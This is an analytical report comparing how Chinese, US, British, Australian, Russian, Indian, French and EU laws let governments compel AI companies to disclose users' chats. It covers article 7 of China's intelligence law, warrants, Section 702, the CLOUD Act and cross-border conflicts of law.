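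Some scholars think the article carries less weight than its fame suggests, including Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center and Donald Clarke, who taught Chinese law at George Washington University. The argument for reading it narrowly starts with its place in the opening chapter of general principles, near a declaration that intelligence officers should be loyal, honest and selfless. The article also doesn't specify how an agency makes a request or what a company must then do. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations.

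The phrase "in accordance with the law" can also be read in more than one way. It could mean that people must help only where some other law obliges them to, in which case article 7 adds almost nothing, or that they must help with any lawful intelligence work, which would make the article very broad. *Kinas underrättelselag* (Hanna Carlsson, 2025), a briefing from Sweden's national knowledge centre on China, quotes article 7 without the phrase, so a Swedish reader would not learn from the quotation that the article is open to interpretation.

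The law also sets no specific penalty for merely declining to help with intelligence work. Article 28 punishes people who obstruct it. A company that hides a server from officers is clearly obstructing them, but one that says it is too busy to search its database might not be, at least if an independent judge were deciding what "obstruct" means.

These are good arguments against the claim that article 7 orders every Chinese person to spy. They do less to protect an AI company, because article 14 lets an agency require help, limited only by the word "necessary". The law also isn't confined to defence, although some of its defenders describe it that way because article 11 directs the agencies towards foreign activities that endanger China. Article 2 says intelligence should inform major national decisions, and article 10 provides for work both at home and abroad. Obtaining a foreign ministry's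 plans for trade talks would easily fit those aims.

A more radical view is that the wording of the law hardly matters. In *New Regulations on Discipline from CCP's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection*, the legal scholar Jerome Cohen wrote of the counter-espionage amendments, and of any Chinese law, that "the secret police are free to ignore it" when they see fit. Carlsson thinks companies find it hard to refuse because of basic power relations and custom, which no statute created. Cory argues that China has no independent judiciary able to review how the state obtains data. If these accounts are right, the state could take a company's data even if the company's lawyers showed that article 7 did not require it to hand them over.

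This reply seems broadly right about cases that the leadership considers important, but it is less convincing about routine ones. A police officer in a provincial city who wants chat logs for a fraud case has to follow procedures, and a large company may well be able to send back a sloppy request. The approval requirements matter more in a case like this than in a hunt for a foreign spy.

The reply also undermines the usual case against Chinese suppliers. If the agencies can ignore the law, then article 7 isn't the reason they can get data from DeepSeek, and they could have got data from other companies before 2017. Carlsson says the law confirmed an existing practice, and the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* makes much the same point. So repealing article 7 would do little to reassure a foreign customer. The better reason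 for concern is that a Chinese company has no institution to turn to when a powerful agency insists. Critics who rely on that reason need evidence about courts, officials and companies, which the text of a statute doesn't provide.

### How far Chinese law reaches

Chinese law applies most clearly to a company like DeepSeek, which has its offices, staff and servers in China. All five rules in the table cover it, and the authorities can enforce them by fining the company, detaining its managers or searching its offices. The company has the same duties when a user is outside China, for example in Madrid.

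The law's reach is less certain when a Chinese parent owns a company abroad, because the text doesn't define "organisation". Carlsson notes that a draft of May 2017 listed companies, political parties, state bodies and others, and that lawmakers replaced the list with the single word, apparently to leave nobody out. Carlsson reads this as allowing the law to cover a Chinese group's foreign subsidiaries. This is an interpretation, since the text never mentions subsidiaries. What Chinese officials can do in practice is clearer. They can't send police to a subsidiary in Paris, but they can tell the parent in China to instruct it. The parent can then dismiss a local manager who refuses, or appoint a Chinese citizen who owes the duty personally.

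The law applies to Chinese citizens wherever they live, and China may treat someone as a citizen even if they hold a foreign passport. Carlsson cites Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen who the Chinese authorities claim has resumed Chinese citizenship. Employees abroad may also have relatives or property in China, which officials could use to pressure them whatever their nationality.

If an American AI company opens an office in Shanghai, Carlsson explains, the law covers the office but not the parent in California. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that Chinese laws may compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to assist intelligence efforts. The risk to such a firm therefore depends largely on what its Shanghai staff can access. China also enforces its data laws against foreign companies' local operations. Cory cites a September 2025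 penalty against the fashion house Dior, which had sent personal information to its French parent without approval.

Some Chinese companies respond to foreign customers' worries by storing data in Singapore. Under article 2 of the Data Security Law, in DigiChina's *Translation*, the law applies to data handling in mainland China, and to handling elsewhere only if it harms China's security, its public interest or its people's lawful rights. Storing Spanish holiday bookings on a server in Singapore would not normally meet that test. But if an engineer in Hangzhou can log in and copy the bookings, officials can get them through their authority over the engineer. The copying would also be data handling in China, so article 35 would apply.

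Storing data in Singapore therefore protects users only if nobody in China can reach it. A separate local company would have to control the passwords and encryption keys, refuse the parent's instructions to hand them over, and keep operating even if the parent objected. A customer should ask for evidence of these arrangements, because the data centre's address proves very little by itself.

If an American host runs its own copy of DeepSeek's weights in Virginia, China can't get the prompts by ordering DeepSeek to hand them over. The Cybersecurity Law also gives China no general authority over the host, because the law's jurisdiction is still limited to networks within China, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China's amended cybersecurity law takes effect*. The amended article 77 does let the Chinese authorities pursue anyone abroad whose activities endanger China's cybersecurity, and freeze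 their assets if the consequences are grave. But that provision concerns conduct such as hacking, and wouldn't cover using a Chinese model to summarise refund requests.

If the cloud company hosting the model has offices and customers in China, it depends on the Chinese authorities' goodwill, and they could pressure it informally even where they have no legal claim. They could also instruct DeepSeek before it trains or releases its next model, including under China's separate rules on model output. Instructions given after a customer downloads a model would not affect that copy unless the customer updated it.

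### What is known of actual demands

No public document has shown a Chinese intelligence or police agency using any of these statutes to obtain a foreign user's conversation from an AI company. The demands that have become public came from regulators. In September 2026, for example, the Cyberspace Administration reportedly summoned seven AI companies to ask whether user data had leaked to Anthropic. The summons shows how quickly officials can call companies to account, but the officials were trying to keep data in the country, not collect it for intelligence.

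An older case shows how a secret demand can come to light. In 2004 state security officers in Beijing asked Yahoo's Chinese operation about the owner of an email account, a journalist named Shi Tao. Shi had sent a foreign website a summary of official instructions to the press about the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison the following year, and Yahoo's role became public because the verdict listed account information from the company among the evidence. None of the statutes in the table existed yet, which supports the view that the state had power over companies before it passed these laws.

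Prosecutors had to show a court where their evidence against Shi came from, but an intelligence agency that reads a foreign official's chats to prepare for trade talks never has to disclose its source. Article 7 obliges the company to keep quiet, and article 29 of the same law provides for detention or prosecution of anyone who leaks secrets about intelligence work. Cory points out that no Chinese transparency rule would reveal when the state gets access. An employee who exposed a demand would take a grave personal risk, probably for the benefit of strangers abroad.

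It is also possible that the state has made few demands to expose. DeepSeek had hardly any foreign users before January 2025, and Chinese intelligence agencies have other ways to get information, including hacking. Cory, a harsh critic of China's data laws, accepts that public evidence can't settle whether the state deliberately gathers foreigners' data through its technology companies or merely could. He argues that the difference matters less than it seems, because the state can get the data on demand either way.

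## What can US law make an AI company do?

American police usually need a judge's warrant to make an AI company hand over someone's conversations. US intelligence agencies can do so more easily when the person is a foreigner outside the United States, because no judge has to consider that person's case. A user in Madrid therefore has about the same protection from US police as an American does, but far less from US intelligence agencies.

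Five powers matter most, and two come from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which also created a secret court to supervise such surveillance.

| Power | Who uses it | What it can obtain | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena under the Stored Communications Act | Police and prosecutors | Name, email address, payment details | Often no judge |
| Warrant under the same Act | Police and prosecutors | Prompts, answers and files | A judge, in each case |
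| National security letter | FBI | The account holder's identity and some records of use | A senior FBI official |
| Individual order under FISA | Intelligence investigators | Contents of communications | A surveillance court judge, for each target |
| Section 702 of FISA | National Security Agency (NSA) and FBI | Contents of foreigners' communications | The surveillance court approves the rules once a year, and agency staff choose the targets |

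If a company refuses any of these demands, a judge can order it to comply and can fine it for contempt if it still refuses. Orders to stop serving foreign customers, such as the one Anthropic received in June 2026, are based on export-control law instead.

### Chats as evidence

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 distinguishes the contents of communications from other records about a customer. Investigators can get basic account details with a subpoena. To get contents, they in practice need a warrant, which means showing a judge probable cause to believe that the account holds evidence of a crime. The Act requires less for some older messages, but a federal appeals court ruled in *Warshak* (2010) that the Constitution requires a warrant for email, and large providers have insisted on one since.

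A prompt probably counts as an electronic communication, even though there is no person at the other end. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, by Stanford's Pfefferkorn, points out that courts have treated visits to websites as electronic communications for more than 20 years, although a computer replies there too. Courts have also counted search queries and the text people enter in web forms as the contents of communications, so prompts should qualify as contents. So should the model's answers, which convey the substance of the exchange. This seems right to most specialists who have written about it, but it rests on analogies with older technology, and a ruling about chatbots would be stronger support.

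Two known warrants suggest that federal investigators accept the argument. In the first, from 2025, a Homeland Security Investigations agent sought the ChatGPT data of the suspected administrator of several child-abuse websites. In messages to an undercover agent, the suspect had mentioned using ChatGPT and quoted some harmless prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a Star Trek character. The warrant required OpenAI to find the account behind those prompts and hand over its data. The warrant application cited the parts of the Act that cover contents. Pfefferkorn warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the applicant, an agent in Portland, Maine, may simply have reused a template for email warrants.

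The FBI used the second warrant to get a suspect's prompts from xAI, the developer of Grok. This time the FBI already knew whose account it wanted. The warrant is still sealed, so outsiders can't tell which law it relied on.

The method in the OpenAI case could affect far more people than the suspect. A company that can find the one account that entered a certain prompt can presumably list every account that entered it. Police could ask who had requested instructions for making a particular drug and receive the names of chemists, novelists and worried parents. Such requests can spread quickly, as Google found with geofence warrants, which police use to request data on every phone near a certain place at a certain time. Pfefferkorn notes that these grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants Google received, until Google changed how it stored location data and could no longer answer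 them. OpenAI's rules require a demand to identify the account "unambiguously", which should exclude requests for everyone who entered a prompt, but a company can change its rules, and a judge could overrule them.

The Act protects foreigners too. In 2011 a federal appeals court applied it to an Indian citizen's Microsoft email account, and by the same reasoning US police would need a warrant to read the chats of someone in Madrid. But they can require the company to preserve those chats without one. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) keeps a user's data for 90 days when it receives a valid preservation request, and investigators can extend this once by another 90 days while they seek a warrant.

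### Data held abroad

An American warrant can reach data stored abroad if an American company still controls it. In a drug case that began in 2013, Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Dublin, and it won on appeal in 2016. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule. The Act requires a provider to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored.

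Under the CLOUD Act, a US warrant can cover data that an American company stores abroad, but investigators still need the warrant. If the Spanish holiday-rental firm rents a model from an American host with servers in Ireland, a US judge can order the host to produce any logs of the guest's message, provided investigators first show probable cause.

OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area through an Irish company. In its policy, it tells police outside Ireland, including American police, to request these users' data through Irish legal process, normally under a treaty. The policy may not be decisive, because a US court would consider whether OpenAI's American company could retrieve the records. If engineers in San Francisco can log in to the Irish company's systems, the court might well decide that the American company controls the data. Chinese police can similarly reach a server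 in Singapore through an engineer in Hangzhou.

### Letters that companies can't discuss

The FBI can demand some records without a judge's approval by issuing a national security letter. The records must be relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. The FBI can use a letter to find out from an AI company who holds an account, but not what the person typed. According to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI issued between about 8,900 and 11,200 letters a year from 2023 to 2025. One letter can cover several accounts, and the FBI made between about 29,000 and 37,000 separate requests a year.

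The FBI's national security letters usually come with a secrecy order. If a senior FBI official certifies that disclosure could endanger national security, an investigation or someone's safety, the company cannot legally tell the customer. If the company objects, the government has to justify the secrecy to a judge, but that can take years. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a letter in 2004. He could not publicly say so until 2010, and he did not win the right to describe everything the FBI had asked for until 2015.

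### How Section 702 works

Congress added Section 702 to FISA in 2008 so that agencies could collect foreigners' communications from American providers without a court order for each person. Once a year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the surveillance court a certification that describes the kinds of intelligence they want but names no targets. They attach rules for choosing targets, handling what they learn about Americans, and searching the results. The court has approved four subjects: foreign governments and related bodies, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, the drug trade. An approved certification lasts up to a year.

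Staff at the NSA or the FBI then choose the targets. Each must be a foreigner they reasonably believe is abroad and expect to have, receive or pass on intelligence of an approved kind. The staff record their reasons and enter a selector, such as an email address or a phone number. Justice Department lawyers check the NSA's choices afterwards, but no judge approves individual targets. A target need not have done anything wrong. A Spanish diplomat might qualify just by knowing what Madrid will offer in trade talks, though the holiday guest with the doctor's letter almost certainly would not.

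The government can then send a provider a directive ordering it to help collect the communications linked to the selector. For an AI company, the selector might be an account's email address, and the communications would be the chats. Nobody has published a directive of this kind. In 2024, Congress banned the agencies outright from collecting messages that merely mention a target, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains. So if an employee of the rental firm pasted the diplomat's email into a chatbot, the government could not collect the employee's chat just because it contained the diplomat's name.

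ODNI estimates that US agencies had 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, about 20 per cent more than in 2024. That year they had 606 targets under the parts of FISA that require a judge to find probable cause for each one. The Section 702 figure may overstate the number of people targeted, because someone with two email addresses counts twice until an agency connects them. It also leaves out everyone who wrote to a target, many of them Americans. ODNI gives no separate figure for AI services.

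### Are AI companies covered?

A directive can go only to an "electronic communication service provider". Until 2024 this meant telephone companies, messaging services, computer storage and processing services offered to the public, and other communications companies with access to people's messages. In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that a company whose name remains secret fell outside the definition, and a higher court agreed in 2023. The New York Times later reported that the company ran a data centre. The higher court observed that Congress could close any gap, and Congress widened the definition in April 2024.

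The definition now also includes any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. Congress exempted hotels, homes, community facilities and places that serve food, which the wording could otherwise cover. The Justice Department assured senators it would use the new category only for the kind of company in the court case. That assurance isn't in the statute, and a later administration could drop it.

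AI companies were probably covered even before the change. FISA takes its definitions of messaging services and storage and processing services from the same body of law as the Stored Communications Act. If Pfefferkorn is right that a chatbot company counts as one or both of these in a criminal case, it also counts under Section 702. A company that disputed this would still have to explain why the servers that hold its users' chats aren't equipment that stores communications. Anthropic includes "directives" among the national-security demands it reports on, so its lawyers presumably think it could receive one. No published ruling has settled the question.

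The definition may also cover companies that run somebody else's model. Airbnb, for instance, runs copies of Qwen on American servers, so US intelligence may be able to obtain its customers' messages. Claiming the hotel exemption probably wouldn't help Airbnb, because the exemption limits only the new category, and a company that carries messages between guests and hosts seems to fit one of the older ones.

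### An expired law that still works

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, for the first time since Congress passed it. The House had rejected an extension the day before, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). But collection continued, because the surveillance court had reportedly approved a new one-year certification in March, and the law keeps existing orders and directives in force until they expire. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that they will expire on 17 March 2027. The government has not published the court's order.

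Some commentators wondered whether providers might now refuse to cooperate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), directives remain binding, the surveillance court can still punish a provider that defies them, and a provider that obeys keeps its protection against lawsuits from customers. The court faced a similar question in 2008, in a dispute with Yahoo, and decided that directives issued under an earlier, temporary law remained in force after that law expired.

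Congress had not renewed Section 702 by early December 2026. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, had described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to act before the new Congress arrived in January, because he expected it to insist on "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden, the law's best-known critic, told Sledge that real reform had never felt so close (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, still treated the outcome as undecided.

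If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a court order for each target once the certification expires. To get one, they would have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A diplomat would often meet that test, but a well-informed businessman might not. An agency that now has hundreds of thousands of targets could also hardly write an application for each. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to identify other ways of collecting the same intelligence, including, if necessary, an executive order.

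### What the companies report

OpenAI received 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Of these, 146 were for contents, 620 were only for other records, and 28 were emergency requests, in which the police say that someone's life or safety is at risk. ChatGPT passed 900 million weekly users in February and had about a billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*. OpenAI therefore received roughly 0.8 or 0.9 requests per million weekly users over the six months, including about one request for contents per six or seven million users.

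OpenAI receives few requests, but the number is growing quickly. It rose about elevenfold in eighteen months, from 71 in the second half of 2024. Weekly users only a little more than doubled between February 2025 and February 2026, so police forces seem to be learning that chats are worth requesting.

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed contents in response to 62 of 75 requests, affecting 84 accounts. Anthropic received far fewer demands in those six months, two for contents and 20 for other records, and supplied data in nine of the 22 cases. It had received none in the first half of 2025. These figures can't be converted into a rate per user because no comparable count of Claude's users is available. Anthropic (2026) had not published figures for the first half of 2026 when it last updated its transparency page in July.

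None of these totals includes national security letters or FISA demands, which companies may report only in broad bands. OpenAI's band for the second half of 2025 was 0–249 demands, affecting 0–249 accounts. Anthropic's was 0–99 for all of 2024, and it had to wait a year by law to publish this narrower band. Either company could have received none, but OpenAI could also have received as many as 249, not far below the 309 ordinary requests it received in the same six months.

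The bands do at least cap the number of OpenAI accounts affected at 249. Even if all of those accounts belonged to Section 702 targets, they would represent fewer than one in a thousand of the 349,823 targets in 2025. Direct demands to OpenAI can therefore have supplied very little of what the agencies collected under that law. The cap doesn't apply to chats the agencies obtained elsewhere, for instance from a cloud company that hosts OpenAI's models for its own customers.

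The totals also leave out requests to deployers. Anthropic encourages governments to approach its business customers directly, and if the FBI asked a travel company for a guest's chat with a Claude-based assistant, the request would not appear in Anthropic's figures. The totals also exclude what companies send without being asked. US law requires them to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they discover, and OpenAI filed 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 for every government request it received. These reports go to a national clearing house, which passes them to the police.

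### How much the safeguards protect

The surveillance court doesn't approve everything it receives, though it has a reputation for doing so. In February 2025 it refused the government's first application to use Section 702 against the drug trade, and approved it in April only after the agencies had tightened their rules. The judges had objected that the rules didn't adequately protect information about Americans, so the refusal didn't directly benefit foreigners.

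A company can also fight a demand in court. Yahoo refused to obey the directives it received in 2007, arguing that they were unconstitutional. It lost, after the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. One day of this would have exceeded the largest fine for withholding data under China's Data Security Law. But Yahoo got a hearing before independent judges and then an appeal. Its Chinese operation apparently had no such court to turn to in 2004, when state security officers asked about Shi Tao. Yahoo's users knew nothing of the American case at the time, and the government released most of the papers in 2014.

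People whose data is collected have a harder time getting to court. Prosecutors must notify a defendant before they use evidence from FISA surveillance, but ODNI reports that none of the notices from 2023 to 2025 involved Section 702. Courts usually dismiss challenges from people who only suspect surveillance. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge from Amnesty International and others because they couldn't show that the government had collected, or was about to collect, their communications.

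Foreigners have one remedy that Americans lack, which President Biden created in 2022, largely to satisfy European judges. People in approved countries can complain about American surveillance to an official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and then to a special review court inside the executive branch. They aren't told whether they were under surveillance. A later president could abolish this process by signing an order. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, reported in September 2025 that the agencies had adopted the required privacy rules. By then, however, the board had lost most of its members, because President Trump had dismissed three of them in January.

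Congress is mostly debating how Section 702 affects Americans. The FBI may search data collected under Section 702 for an American's name without a warrant, which it did 7,413 times in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. Civil liberties groups such as EFF (2026) want a judge to approve these searches. The government mainly defends the programme as useful, saying that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (Michigan Public, 2026). That may be a good reason to keep collecting the data, but it doesn't show that requiring a warrant for searches about Americans would do much damage. The proposed requirement would not cover searches for foreigners abroad.

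Agencies can avoid all of these procedures by buying data. The Stored Communications Act restricts what communications providers may give the government but not what data brokers may sell it, and American intelligence agencies have acknowledged buying commercial data. In November 2026 EFF and more than 25 other groups asked Congress to end such purchases where the government would otherwise need a court order. In December 2025 the security company Koi found that browser extensions with about eight million users were copying people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants and passing them to a data broker. An agency that bought such conversations would not have to send OpenAI or Anthropic a demand that the company could challenge or count.

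## How do other countries' laws compare, and what happens when two laws conflict?

The United Kingdom, Australia, Russia, India and France all let their security services demand a company's data in secret, much as China and the United States do. The countries differ more in whether they can order a company to change its product and in who can challenge the order. The table compares their national-security powers. Ordinary police often work under stricter rules.

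| Country | Who authorises a demand | Can it be secret? | Does it cover foreigners abroad? | Can it require a product change? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Police or state security officials | Yes | Yes | Possibly, as "technical support" | Complaint to the authorities |
| United States | Agency staff, under rules a court approves each year | Yes | Yes | Unsettled; the FBI dropped a 2016 attempt against Apple | Courts for companies; a review body for some foreigners |
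| United Kingdom | A minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | A special tribunal |
| Australia | An agency head, or the Attorney-General for new capabilities | Yes | Yes, though contents need a warrant | Yes, unless it creates a "systemic weakness" | Courts, on limited grounds |
| Russia | A court, but the company need not see the order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Russian courts |
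| India | A senior home ministry official | Yes | Yes | Mostly no | A committee of officials; the High Courts |
| France | The Prime Minister, after an independent commission's opinion | Yes | Yes | No general power | The commission, which can go to court |

All seven governments can seek the data of foreigners abroad, so a customer who changes supplier to avoid one government's demands will usually be exposed to another's.

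### Britain's order to Apple

Section 253 of the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to build or keep the means to comply with later warrants. The notice can require the company to remove encryption it has applied. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve the notice, and the company must not reveal it without permission. The authorities still need a warrant or similar authorisation to collect anyone's data. The Act covers foreign firms that serve people in the UK, and its broad definition of a telecommunications operator probably includes AI companies.

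Apple's Advanced Data Protection kept the keys to a customer's online backups on the customer's own devices, so Apple couldn't read the backups even with a warrant. In January 2025, according to Computer Weekly, Britain's Home Office ordered Apple to provide access. The *Explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025) from FIPR, a British internet policy think tank, describes a blanket order covering Apple's users worldwide. Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users that February.

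The order is still secret. Computer Weekly took its account of the scope from a tribunal document based on "assumed facts", which let judges hear legal arguments without deciding whether the facts are true. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, thinks Apple effectively complied by withdrawing the feature, whereas FIPR calls the withdrawal a refusal. If the order covered users worldwide, FIPR would be right, because withdrawing the feature only in Britain could not have satisfied it.

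American politicians objected strongly. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, this time only for British users' data. Apple's first legal challenge ended because circumstances had changed, and it brought a second in July 2026. The British government let Apple discuss the matter with the US Vice President and Attorney General but not with Congress, according to a letter from two members of Congress that the tribunal quotes in its judgment.

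The Investigatory Powers Tribunal gave that judgment on 19 November (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The government had argued that even confirming that a notice existed would damage national security. The judges disagreed and, Martin reports, stated that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". They have not decided whether the notice is lawful, and expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

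The government compares its powers to a judge-approved search of a criminal's home. The comparison is fair for a warrant but poor for the notice. Searching one home doesn't make others less secure, whereas Apple's British customers lost a protection against hackers and foreign governments even though nobody suspected them of anything. The government also told Martin that the notice only requires Apple to maintain its existing ability to help investigators, but that requirement could stop a company from ever making its product more private.

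A similar notice might prevent an AI company from offering zero retention or confidential computing to British customers. Amendments passed in 2024 also let ministers require a company to warn them before it makes changes that would reduce their access.

### Australia, Russia and India

Under Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018, the head of a police or security agency can order a company to use abilities it already has, for instance by decrypting a file it holds the key to. Only the Attorney-General, with the communications minister's agreement, can order a company to build a new one. Neither order needs a judge's approval, and anyone who reveals one without permission risks five years in prison. The Act applies to any electronic service with at least one user in Australia, which must include nearly every large AI company.

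Section 317ZG of the Australian law forbids orders that would create a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology. A weakness that targets a particular person's device or account doesn't count. The ban would probably rule out an order to weaken encryption for every customer, but it might well allow an order to copy one customer's prompts. The government's reports on the law's first four years recorded no orders to build a new ability. However, those reports covered only law enforcement, and the domestic intelligence agency keeps its figures secret.

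Russia relies less on asking companies for data because its security service, the FSB, can often take the data itself. Telecommunications operators must install equipment, known as SORM, that gives the FSB a direct connection to their networks. Officers need a court order to read someone's messages but don't have to show it to the operator. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Zakharov* (2015) that this arrangement was particularly prone to abuse. Laws passed in 2016 require operators and online messaging services to keep the contents of messages for up to six months. Under the same laws, messaging services must give the FSB the means to decode encrypted messages.

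The FSB has used these powers against Yandex, Russia's largest search company, which also makes the Alice assistant and the YandexGPT models. In June 2019 the Russian news outlet RBC reported that the FSB had asked Yandex for the encryption keys to its email and file-storage services, and that Yandex had not provided them. Officials soon announced that the two sides had resolved the matter but did not explain how. In 2023 a Moscow court fined Yandex 2 million roubles, then about $24,000, for refusing to give the FSB information about users. These cases concern older services, not chatbots, but they are better evidence of intelligence demands than anything public about China's AI companies.

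One country's data-access law can also expose people in other countries. From September 2023, Russia required taxi services to give the FSB constant access to their booking records. Finland's data protection authority briefly barred Yandex's taxi service in Finland from sending passengers' data to Russia because it feared the rule would cover rides in Helsinki.

In February 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Podchasov* that Russia had violated users' privacy by requiring the messaging service Telegram to help decrypt end-to-end encrypted chats. The court reasoned that providing this help would weaken protection for everyone. Russia had already left the human rights convention and could ignore the judgment. Britain still belongs to the convention, so Apple can cite *Podchasov* at its hearing in 2027.

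In India, section 69 of the Information Technology Act 2000 lets the government intercept or decrypt information on any computer for reasons that include national security, public order and the investigation of any offence. The home secretary, a senior civil servant, normally approves the order, and a committee of other civil servants reviews it afterwards. Staff who refuse to help can go to prison for up to seven years.

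India's rules require a company to decrypt information only if it encrypted the information itself or can unlock it, which makes them narrower than Britain's. Large messaging services must also be able to identify who first sent a message. WhatsApp, which says it could not do this without breaking its encryption, challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in 2021. The rule doesn't cover a chatbot that only answers its user, because no message passes between people.

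### Europe's own powers

European customers sometimes choose a European developer, such as Mistral AI of France, to avoid American and Chinese government demands, but they then have to consider French ones. The French Prime Minister authorises intelligence surveillance after receiving an independent commission's opinion, and companies that provide encryption must hand over any keys they hold. France has no equivalent of the British notice. In March 2025 the National Assembly rejected a proposal to make encrypted messaging services give investigators access. French law protects foreigners abroad less well than people in France. Foreigners abroad can complain to the commission, but only the commission can then take the case to France's highest administrative court.

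The EU leaves national security to its member states, but it has a common system for obtaining data in criminal investigations. Since August 2026, its e-evidence regulation has let authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to produce data, usually within ten days. A judge must approve orders for the contents of messages. The regulation applies to companies that serve people in the EU, wherever they keep the data, so the EU now claims much the same reach over foreign servers as the US does under its CLOUD Act. The regulation covers services that store or process data for their users, which probably includes many business chatbots, but courts have not yet settled how far it applies to AI.

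European judges also restrict what member states can require companies to keep. In September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, concluded that several parts of a Belgian law on keeping communications records breached EU law, according to the court's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). The records include details such as location and who contacted whom. Szpunar would still allow governments to require general storage of such records if companies kept the different types strictly separate. The court often follows its advisers but doesn't have to.

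### An American order for logs in Frankfurt

Suppose the Spanish holiday-rental firm uses a chatbot from an American provider, which keeps the firm's logs in Frankfurt. American investigators working on a fraud case get a US warrant for one guest's conversations. Under the CLOUD Act, the warrant covers those logs even though they are in Germany.

European law, by contrast, restricts the disclosure of personal data to foreign authorities. Under article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a foreign court's order for personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement. The United States and Germany have a treaty under which American prosecutors can ask the German authorities to get the logs, but this can take months. Article 48 also allows data to be sent abroad on the GDPR's other grounds, such as protecting someone's life,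 but an ordinary fraud case would probably not qualify.

If the provider hands over the logs, a European regulator could fine it up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But if it refuses, the American judge could hold it in contempt.

The provider can ask the judge to withdraw or narrow the warrant out of respect for European law, a principle called comity. The judge would weigh how much the case depends on the logs, whether prosecutors could get them through the treaty instead, and how strongly Germany objects. The CLOUD Act created a more formal right to object, but only when the other country has a special agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. The EU began negotiating one in 2019 but has not concluded it.

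Comity might not protect the provider. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), a civil case, the US Supreme Court held that a French law against disclosing evidence did not remove an American court's power to order its disclosure. The provider can make a serious argument under Article 48, but an American judge decides whether it succeeds.

An intelligence demand would be even harder for European law to stop. If the US government used Section 702 to request the logs, the provider would normally have to keep the request secret, so the Spanish firm could not object and a German regulator could not punish the disclosure unless it found out about it.

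### Schrems II and the fight over data transfers

Section 702 is at the centre of a long European dispute over whether companies may send personal data to the United States. EU law generally allows this only if the data will have protection "essentially equivalent" to Europe's. The European Commission can declare that a country meets this standard, and it has done so three times for the United States, each time covering only companies that join an agreed scheme. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) recounts that the Court of Justice struck down the first two decisions, in 2015 and 2020, because of American surveillance and the weak remedies for Europeans.

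The 2020 judgment is known as Schrems II after Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer behind both cases. The court found that US law did not limit surveillance under Section 702 to what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no independent tribunal to hear their complaints. It let companies keep using standard contracts for transfers but required them to check the law of the destination country. If the contract can't provide enough protection there, companies must add safeguards or stop sending the data.

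The third decision, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. It relies on President Biden's 2022 order, including the review court for foreigners. More than 3,700 organisations are members, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). If the American provider is one of them, it can normally let an engineer in California open the Frankfurt logs to fix a fault without a separate contract for the transfer.

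Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework and lost in September 2025. The judges found the review court independent enough. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, they also held that American agencies may collect data in bulk without prior approval if a court can review the collection afterwards. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025, and the case was still undecided on 19 November 2026. ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026) reports that the court has allowed Microsoft to join the case in defence of the framework.

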